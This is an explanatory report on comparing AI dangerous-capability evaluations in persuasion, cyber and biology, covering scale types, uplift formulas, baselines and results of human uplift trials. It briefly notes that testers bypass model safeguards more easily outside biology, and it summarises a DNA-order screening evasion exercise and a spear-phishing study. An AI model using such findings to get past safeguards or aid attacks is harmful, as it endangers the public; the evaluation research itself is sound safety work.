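# Common metrics for comparing AI persuasion, cyber and biological capability

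## What a common measure has to do

AI companies and governments test advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone do large-scale damage. Three of the areas they test are persuasion (changing what people believe or do), cyber attack (breaking into computer systems) and biology (helping to produce or release a dangerous pathogen). Specialists in each area built their own tests and chose their own units, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a model's cyber abilities are more dangerous than its biological ones. A common measure would put all three areas on one scale.

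### One result from each domain

Persuasion researchers mostly experiment on volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations with AI moved agreement 13.9 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did.

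Cyber testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds several. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed on average 22 of the 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network.

Researchers usually measure biological capability with a written exam. Anthropic reports in its safety documentation that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Human experts averaged 0.221.

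There is no way to convert between 13.9 points of agreement, 22 steps and 58% of the marks. Units differ even within a domain. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses a five-point agreement scale, while *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also counts petition signatures and donations. Some biology studies use exam marks, while others count the laboratory tasks that participants finish by hand. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers all three domains but uses a separate axis for each: percentage points of attitude change, "flags" captured on a cyber range, and answers compared with those of people with PhDs.

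### Who needs the comparison

The most practical use of a common measure is in setting safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes commitments under which a developer that finds a given dangerous capability must have expensive protections in place, or delay. If the trigger is set at a much lower level of danger in one domain than in another, the developer spends money on protections that do little in the first domain and leaves a gap in the second. Karnofsky therefore looked for threats that met a shared bar of either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. But he concedes that nobody quite knows how to put a dollar value on a manipulated election or a major intelligence breach.

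AISI found that its testers could often get around a model's safeguards much more easily for other malicious requests than for biological ones. This difference makes sense only if most of the danger lies in biology, and judging whether it does requires a way to compare the danger across domains.

Testing budgets raise a similar problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial in a wet lab, where people do biological work by hand. By contrast, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range cost $168. Left to themselves, evaluators will probably gather most evidence where testing is cheapest, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

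A common measure also has to help establish which domain could lead to catastrophe first. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that cyber threats are materialising faster than others because attacks take place entirely online and AI training favours skills that a computer can check. This is plausible, but the argument is based on the nature of the domains rather than on measurements from a shared scale.

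### From test score to damage

Capability, propensity, harm and risk are easily confused in this debate. Capability is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, including whether it refuses. Harm is the resulting damage in the world, measured in deaths, dollars or changed votes. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

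Most tests in the three domains aim to measure capability, and testers try to keep propensity from affecting the results. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training against harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get from those models. A highly capable model can be dangerous without any bad propensity, because it may obediently do what a criminal asks. A badly behaved model with little skill may not do much damage.

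Turning a model's capability into harm takes a good deal that no model supplies. CSIS pictures this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is made of what that actor already has, such as money, expertise, materials, access and staff. AI adds rungs, but only some of those needed. It can write propaganda but doesn't supply an audience that trusts the author, and it can help design an experiment but doesn't supply the materials. The same model can therefore leave a novice far from the gate and get a well-equipped laboratory through it. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

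A simple formula ties the later links together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × success probability × average harm per success

The harm from a gain in capability depends on how often people attempt attacks and how much damage each success does, and no capability test measures either. As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 1,000 cyber attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, while someone attempts a biological attack once a decade and a success costs $1 trillion. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% in each domain, expected harm grows by $10 million a year in cyber and by $1 billion a year in biology, which is 100 times as much.

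The four main candidate measures fall at different points along this chain. Expert working time, the number of hours a skilled human would need for the work the AI did, is close to the test. Uplift is how much access to the model changes a person's or group's performance, compared with a stated baseline of what they would achieve without it. The cost of achieving a given harm is what an attacker must spend, with the model's help, to cause a fixed amount of damage. Expected casualties or damage is the result of the formula.

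The best place on the chain to measure depends on the decision. Measures near the test score are cheap to run and repeatable, and they are good enough for deciding whether a new model deserves a closer look. Someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost wants a figure near the harm end, though much of that figure will rest on estimates of how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do.

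### What each kind of scale permits

A shared unit helps only if the numbers support the comparison someone wants to make. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which operations are valid on their numbers, and three of his types are relevant to AI testing.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of its grades. For example, Anthropic asks outside experts to rate a model's help with a catastrophic scenario from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert's). A 4 means more help than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Anthropic could relabel the five grades 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 without losing any information. Ordinal ratings can therefore be ranked and summarized by a median, which is what Anthropic reports (its biology experts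 gave a median of 2), but they can't be used to calculate meaningful averages or rates of growth.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so warming from 10° to 20° is the same rise as warming from 20° to 30°, and it makes sense to say that the temperature rose faster this week than last. But its zero is a convention, so it doesn't make sense to say that 20° is twice as hot as 10°. The same two readings in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

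A ratio scale adds a true zero, so it permits all three comparisons: "higher", "rising faster" and "twice as much". Working time is an example, since a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task whether time is measured in hours or minutes. Money and deaths are also measured on ratio scales.

Many AI test scores are not ratio scales of ability, although they look like them. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in virology, about 2.6 times the experts' 0.221, but that ratio describes only marks on that exam. Adding easy questions would shrink it, so it doesn't show that the model knows 2.6 times as much virology. Counts of steps completed on a cyber range have the same problem, because some steps are much harder than others.

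Attitude ratings allow slightly stronger comparisons. Researchers who average them treat the 0-to-100 scale as an interval scale, which assumes that moving someone from 45 to 55 is as large a change as moving them from 85 to 95. If that assumption holds, the change in rating has a true zero, which is no change. A ten-point shift is then twice a five-point shift, even though a person at 60 does not agree "twice as much" as a person at 30. This matters for uplift because it is also a difference between two readings.

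Growth rates on ratio scales can be calculated without a common unit, but two growth rates are comparable across domains only when they describe the same quantity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The square of that length would have doubled in half the time, and no one has shown whether danger grows in proportion to task length, its square or its square root.

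### Four conditions

A common measure first needs a unit that means the same thing in each domain. Deaths and dollars meet this requirement fairly well, but steps and exam marks don't. The standard statistical fix is to divide each result by the spread of scores among the participants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* does this for attitudes, dividing each change by the standard deviation of the initial ratings. The result has no unit, and the same calculation would work for laboratory novices or hackers. But the divisor depends on how varied each group happened to be, so half a standard deviation of political opinion and half a standard deviation of laboratory skill are numerically equal but don't represent the same amount of change.

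Evaluators must also be able to take the measurement in each domain, and the obstacles differ. In cyber, testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on their own machines in a cyber range. Persuasion studies can use real people with real opinions, but no one can rerun an election with and without the AI. Biology is the hardest case. Karnofsky describes the experiment that would settle the matter, in which capable non-experts try to produce and release a weapon, some with the model and some without, but points out that nobody can run it. Evaluators have to use harmless tasks of similar difficulty instead, and they argue about how similar those tasks are.

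A common measure has to reflect danger as well as skill, and in each domain the tests differ from real conditions in their own way. In cyber, the 32-step network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The newer range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run has stronger protections but, as Zorz notes, no people or AI responding to the intrusion. In persuasion, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. That decline matters much more if the vote is next year than if it is tomorrow. In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cautions that help with separate laboratory skills does not show that a novice could complete a whole virus-building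 project.

Finally, the answer should not depend on an arbitrary choice of tasks or comparison group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI led ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points but elite debaters by only 4.6. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, shows every model it evaluated beating human experts on a test about human pathogens. But each expert answered only a subset of the questions, matched to that expert, while the models were tested on all of them. Results in cyber also depend on the choice of tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more for estimating how well the best models handle long tasks, and it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (units of text the model reads or writes). Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a figure.

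Evaluators have to choose a comparison group, and they can justify the choice before seeing any results by basing it on the threat. If the worry is a novice with an internet connection, they should compare against people like that. But the actor of concern differs by domain. It might be a lone amateur in biology, a criminal group in cyber, and a well-funded campaign in persuasion. Using the same group in every domain makes the results look more comparable but fits some threats badly, while matching the group to the threat gives each domain a different baseline.

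## Uplift over a human baseline and the ways to compute it

Uplift measures how much a model helps the people who use it. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised controlled trial. They recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half access to the model, set everyone the same task and compare how the two groups do. The random choice matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such trials human uplift studies, though they admit the name is misleading because some of the trials find no improvement.

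Organisations use "uplift" in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which involves no human performance.

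### Skill and help

A model can outscore experts and still give little uplift. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounts that the eight-week laboratory trial that followed found no significant effect of AI access on whether novices completed the core tasks. In an exam the questions are already written, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and carry it out by hand. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments.

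*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a study for Amazon. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Reviewers judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% to 69% of the assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. But only the plans for radiological weapons improved enough to meet the study's definition of "material uplift".

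*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, to separate the AI's own skill from the help it gives users. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time alone and 50% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeds 60% of the time. The uplift is 30 percentage points, but a trial without the AI-alone condition would miss that users would do better still by handing the AI the whole task.

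Persuasion experiments often leave out the condition in which a human persuader works with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed members of the public at persuasion by 8.2 points, but none of the human persuaders worked with the AI. The figure is a fair estimate of uplift for a campaign that can replace its canvassers with AI, but not for a canvasser who uses AI to prepare.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

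Suppose a share p₀ of people succeed at a task without the model and a share p₁ succeed with it. There are three common ways to combine these shares into one number, and the table applies each to two hypothetical domains. The third uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1.

| Measure | Formula | Domain A: 1% to 3% | Domain B: 50% to 75% |
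|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | 2 points | 25 points |
| Ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 3.06 | 3 |

Uplift is far larger in domain B when computed as a difference, twice as large in domain A when computed as a ratio, and almost equal in the two when computed as an odds ratio. Anyone who picks the formula after seeing the results can therefore decide which domain appears more dangerous.

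The difference is the natural choice for estimating harm, because the extra harm is proportional to the percentage points the model adds to the probability of success. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio. It is easy to explain, and they argue that because it has no unit, it allows comparison between domains that use different measures. It is also useful when the present level of harm is known, because the added harm can then be estimated without counting attempts. If criminals cause $10 million of damage a year in some line of cybercrime and a model triples their success rate, the damage rises by $20 million, provided nothing else changes. This works less well in biology, where there have been so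 few successful attacks that there is hardly any present harm to multiply.

Another weakness of the ratio is that its maximum depends on the baseline. If half of people already succeed without the model, no model can more than double the rate. The ranking of the domains also changes if we compare failure rates instead of success rates, because failures fall only from 99% to 97% in domain A but halve in domain B. And when nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, the ratio would be infinite whether the model group had one lucky success or forty successes.

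Ratios are also not comparable merely because they have no unit. Vaccaro and colleagues include subjective quality scores among the measures that can be compared using ratios, but those scores, like the agreement ratings in persuasion studies, have no true zero. Renumbering a 0-to-10 scale as 1 to 11 would turn a rise from 2 to 4 into one from 3 to 5, and the ratio would drop from 2 to 1.67.

Statisticians like the odds ratio because the size of the effect is the same whether they count successes or failures, and because it has no ceiling. But it is easily mistaken for a ratio of probabilities, and readers can't tell much about harm from it unless they know the baseline. An odds ratio of 3 raises a 1% chance to 2.9%, a 50% chance to 75% and a 90% chance to 96.4%. The simplest remedy is for every study to publish both groups' success rates, so that readers can calculate all three measures.

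### Compared with what

Each of these formulas needs a baseline. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a trial's control condition (what its comparison group may use) from the baseline for judging results across studies and years. The control group in a biology trial typically has the internet but no AI model. A baseline can also be limited to the tools available at a set date, such as 2021, or exclude generative AI altogether. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the latter approach, first estimating the risk from cyber attackers who get no significant benefit from AI, then the risk if all of them make full use of it.

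*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that a control group allowed to use the internet but not AI may still get some AI help. Search engines now build AI into their results, and many websites carry AI-written text. People in the control group can also open a chatbot at home. This help tends to make measured uplift too small.

The most disputed baseline is other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicated in their safety policies that they took competitors' models into account. The case for doing so is that withholding a capability achieves little if people can already get it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models that anyone can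 download, and holds that a new one adds minimal risk if it only matches what is already cheap and accessible.

This baseline rises with every release. Suppose 2% of attempts at some attack succeed without AI, and each year's best model adds two points, raising the rate to 4%, 6%, 8% and then 10%. Uplift over the previous year's rate is always two points, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25. A company that acts only on a rise of three points would never act, even though the success rate has risen to five times the original baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each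 downloadable model against the previous one.

Williams and colleagues add that a company can rarely be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how well it is protected. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unprotected model adds risk. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a rival had more fatal crashes.

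The choice between the two baselines depends on what the evaluation is for. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it would add to the models already available, while a government planning its defences needs to know how much AI has added altogether. Comparisons between domains should use the same baseline in each. If evaluators compare a biology model with the internet and a cyber model with last year's best AI, biology may look more dangerous simply because its baseline is older. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no such baseline to subtract when an AI acts without a human user.

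### Help for whom

Uplift also depends on who gets the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can divide up the work and act on the information.

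States and similarly well-funded groups are already capable, so they may gain less than novices in relative terms but more in absolute terms. Which group gains more can therefore depend on whether uplift is computed as a ratio or a difference. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a state's from 60% to 70%, the novice's chance is multiplied by 10 and the state's by 1.17, but the novice gains 0.9 percentage points and the state gains 10.

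Even "novice" needs defining. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone with a degree in the field. Experience with AI also matters. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

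In biology, there is a dispute about whether to study novices at all. Those who would rather study experts argue that experts benefit first, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, models may have been helping experts for years. They also note that people with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and that a senior US biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Such people may lack only one technique or piece of knowledge, which a model can supply.

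Novices far outnumber experts, so a model that helps each novice only slightly can still cause more successful attacks among novices than among experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 of the 200,000 with biology PhDs. If all of them tried, and a model raised an expert's chance of success by 20 percentage points and a novice's by 0.1, the expected number of extra successes would be 0.04 among experts and 0.3 among novices. An expert's attack would have to do 7.5 times as much damage as a novice's for the added harm from the two groups to be equal.

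That calculation depends on the assumption that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and it no longer holds if novices gain nothing. But it shows that even a tiny uplift for novices could matter a great deal. The argument that experts benefit first is about timing, so it holds whichever group would eventually do more harm. Trials with experts therefore give better early warning, while trials with novices are essential for estimating the eventual size of the risk.

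Expert trials are harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at novel research is difficult to define. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so the stronger ones could easily end up in one group in a small trial. A crossover design reduces this problem by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without. Half the experts use the model on their first task, and the other half use it on their second.

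### How much uplift is "material"

AI companies' safety policies tie stronger safeguards to uplift, but they usually don't give a number for how much uplift triggers them. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, OpenAI has promised to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic has promised to track whether a model can "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon. Amazon's policy refers to "material" uplift. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that each company judges its results against its own threshold, and that trials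 of expert uplift aren't standardised.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should be based on an explicit account of the threat, and that regulators do not yet need a single pass-or-fail answer. For a lone attacker with few resources, for example, uplift might mean being able to finish a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment.

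Gupta and colleagues call uplift material if, on any of their measures, the improvement is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scale. The improvement must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. This definition is much clearer than "meaningful", but it relies on the difference formula. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 10%, that nine-point rise would not be material on that measure, while a rise from 50% to 60% could be.

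Vaccaro and colleagues instead give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. A rise from 1% to 10% would meet that standard, but a rise from 50% to 60% would not. Gupta and colleagues use a stricter significance test to guard against false alarms from their many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real dangers, and they consider missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm.

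A company could instead decide how much extra harm it is willing to accept and calculate how much uplift that allows. In the previous section's hypothetical example, each point of uplift added $10 million a year of expected harm in cyber and $1 billion in biology. A company willing to accept at most $100 million a year of extra harm from its model in each domain could allow 10 points of uplift in cyber but only a tenth of a point in biology. A trial of a few hundred people could not reliably detect an effect that small.

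## Uplift measured in biology, cyber and persuasion

Biology has more trials comparing people working with and without AI than cyber or persuasion. Cyber has only a few, and persuasion researchers usually test AI as a replacement for a human persuader rather than as an aid to one.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest biology trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which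 materials to use.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

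The range is so wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of forecasters and specialists expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift but weak evidence against a moderate one.

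The models did seem to help people get further. The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had committed to in advance.

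Access to the models was evidently not enough. In the cell-culture task, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. Everyone started in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

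A smaller trial had a result more favourable to AI, but it was much too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience had about three days to complete a common procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

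Everyone who failed could try again. The study reports that one more person in each group then succeeded, which would make the totals four and two, but it gives them as four and three. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers conclude that trials like theirs are more useful for observing how people work with AI than for testing statistical significance. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT they tried kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

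### Novices at a computer

Gains from AI are much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming exercises from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each under one of the two conditions.

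Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The study's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, pools all eight sets, and its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

The study's separate "nearly four times" figure applies only to the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, where the average score rose from 0.104 to 0.413. Zhang and colleagues present this as the most extreme case, but the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by a larger factor, about 5.4, from 0.051 to 0.277, though the absolute gain was smaller. The largest absolute gain was on a DNA-design exercise, where the score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

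AI gave no advantage on two exercises. On a long virology problem, people with AI averaged 0.534 and people without it averaged 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed AI's main advantage, which was finding that paper. On an exercise in evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. The time limits favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half on most sets, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone usually did better than the novices using them. On a set about practical research skills, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while novices with AI averaged 0.422.

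### Experts and newer models

The first trials with more experienced people found little uplift. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to research how someone might create a biological threat, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues also describe a RAND exercise in which teams wrote attack plans with and without AI, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability.

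Later results are stronger, but nearly all come from one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 tally of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

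Anthropic also ran a harder exercise for PhD-level experts, who had to write a step-by-step plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts with Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as a control group that had only internet access. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5.

These ratios understate how much the later model added. The Opus 4 trial lasted two days and the Opus 4.5 trial four, and the extra time also helped the control group, who worked without AI. Control-group averages, calculated from Anthropic's figures, were about 0.27 in the first trial and 0.34 in the second. The gain from using the model therefore grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose by only 8%.

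Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important signal. Even one critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was just under 2, and the plans written with it still averaged 5.8 critical failures. If Anthropic had compared the experts who used Opus 4.5 with the control group from the Opus 4 trial, the ratio would have been about 2.4. That comparison would have been unfair because the earlier group had half as much time, but it shows that the choice of control group can easily determine whether a result crosses a threshold.

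A later model seems to have passed the second mark. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5 (slightly below Anthropic's original figure). Nobody produced a complete plan. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one failure between models may be mostly noise.

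For its most recent models, Anthropic relies more on judgement. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, it says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. Instead it describes expert ratings and a team exercise. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model added. Anthropic also thinks, as a judgement rather than a measured uplift, that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical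 or biological weapons.

The AI company Reflection ran a small trial with late-2026 models before it released its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model that anyone can download. On a marking scheme devised with outside experts, Beam's users averaged 0.4 and Kimi's 6.6, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.

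Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are consistent with that, but the trial had no group without AI, so it measured only Beam's effect relative to Kimi K3's. That comparison may partly reflect how often each model refuses to help. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

### Cyber: few people, many models

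Controlled trials of human attackers are scarce. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes one that Meta ran for its Llama 3 405B model. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither the novices nor the experts improved significantly. Because the trial did not use a crossover design, everyone used the model second, and practice or tiredness could have hidden or imitated an effect.

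Phishing has a more informative experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link. They divided the volunteers into four groups:

- 12% clicked on a generic phishing email
- 54% clicked on an email written by human experts
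- 54% clicked on an email from an AI that had researched the recipient online
- 56% clicked on an AI email that a person had checked and improved

This is one of the few experiments in any domain to test people alone, AI alone and the two together. It also shows how much uplift depends on the user. An attacker who could otherwise send only generic emails raises the click rate by 42 percentage points by handing the job to the AI, while an expert who works with the AI gains 2 points, equivalent to half a person in groups of about 25. The expert mainly saves time, which the click rate does not measure.

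Cyber testing has since moved largely to models acting alone, partly because these tests are quicker to run. Testers can have a model attack a cyber range dozens of times in the days before a release. A human trial needs recruits, supervision and weeks of work, and the model may be out of date by the time the results are ready. Another reason is that the person now contributes less than before. A novice may only slow down a model that can finish the attack by itself.

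Anthropic, for instance, judges Claude Mythos 5's cyber skills by how the model itself performs on tests. On tests such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), Mythos 5 scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly higher than Claude Mythos Preview.

Scores like these can stand in for uplift when the attacker is a novice who could never have broken into a network unaided but can tell a model to do it. The novice gains roughly the model's own success rate. Calculating uplift for a skilled criminal group also requires the group's success rate on the same network without AI, which testers rarely measure. People who need a figure for such groups usually ask experts to estimate one.

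### Persuasion: replacing the persuader

Persuasion experiments are far larger than those in biology and cyber. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments by AISI and its university partners, covering 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked, typically for about nine minutes, with a model that was trying to change their minds. The researchers then compared these participants' agreement with the model's position, again on a 0-to-100 scale, with that of people who had no such conversation.

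The most persuasive set-up moved agreement by 15.9 points on average. How developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a short message it had written.

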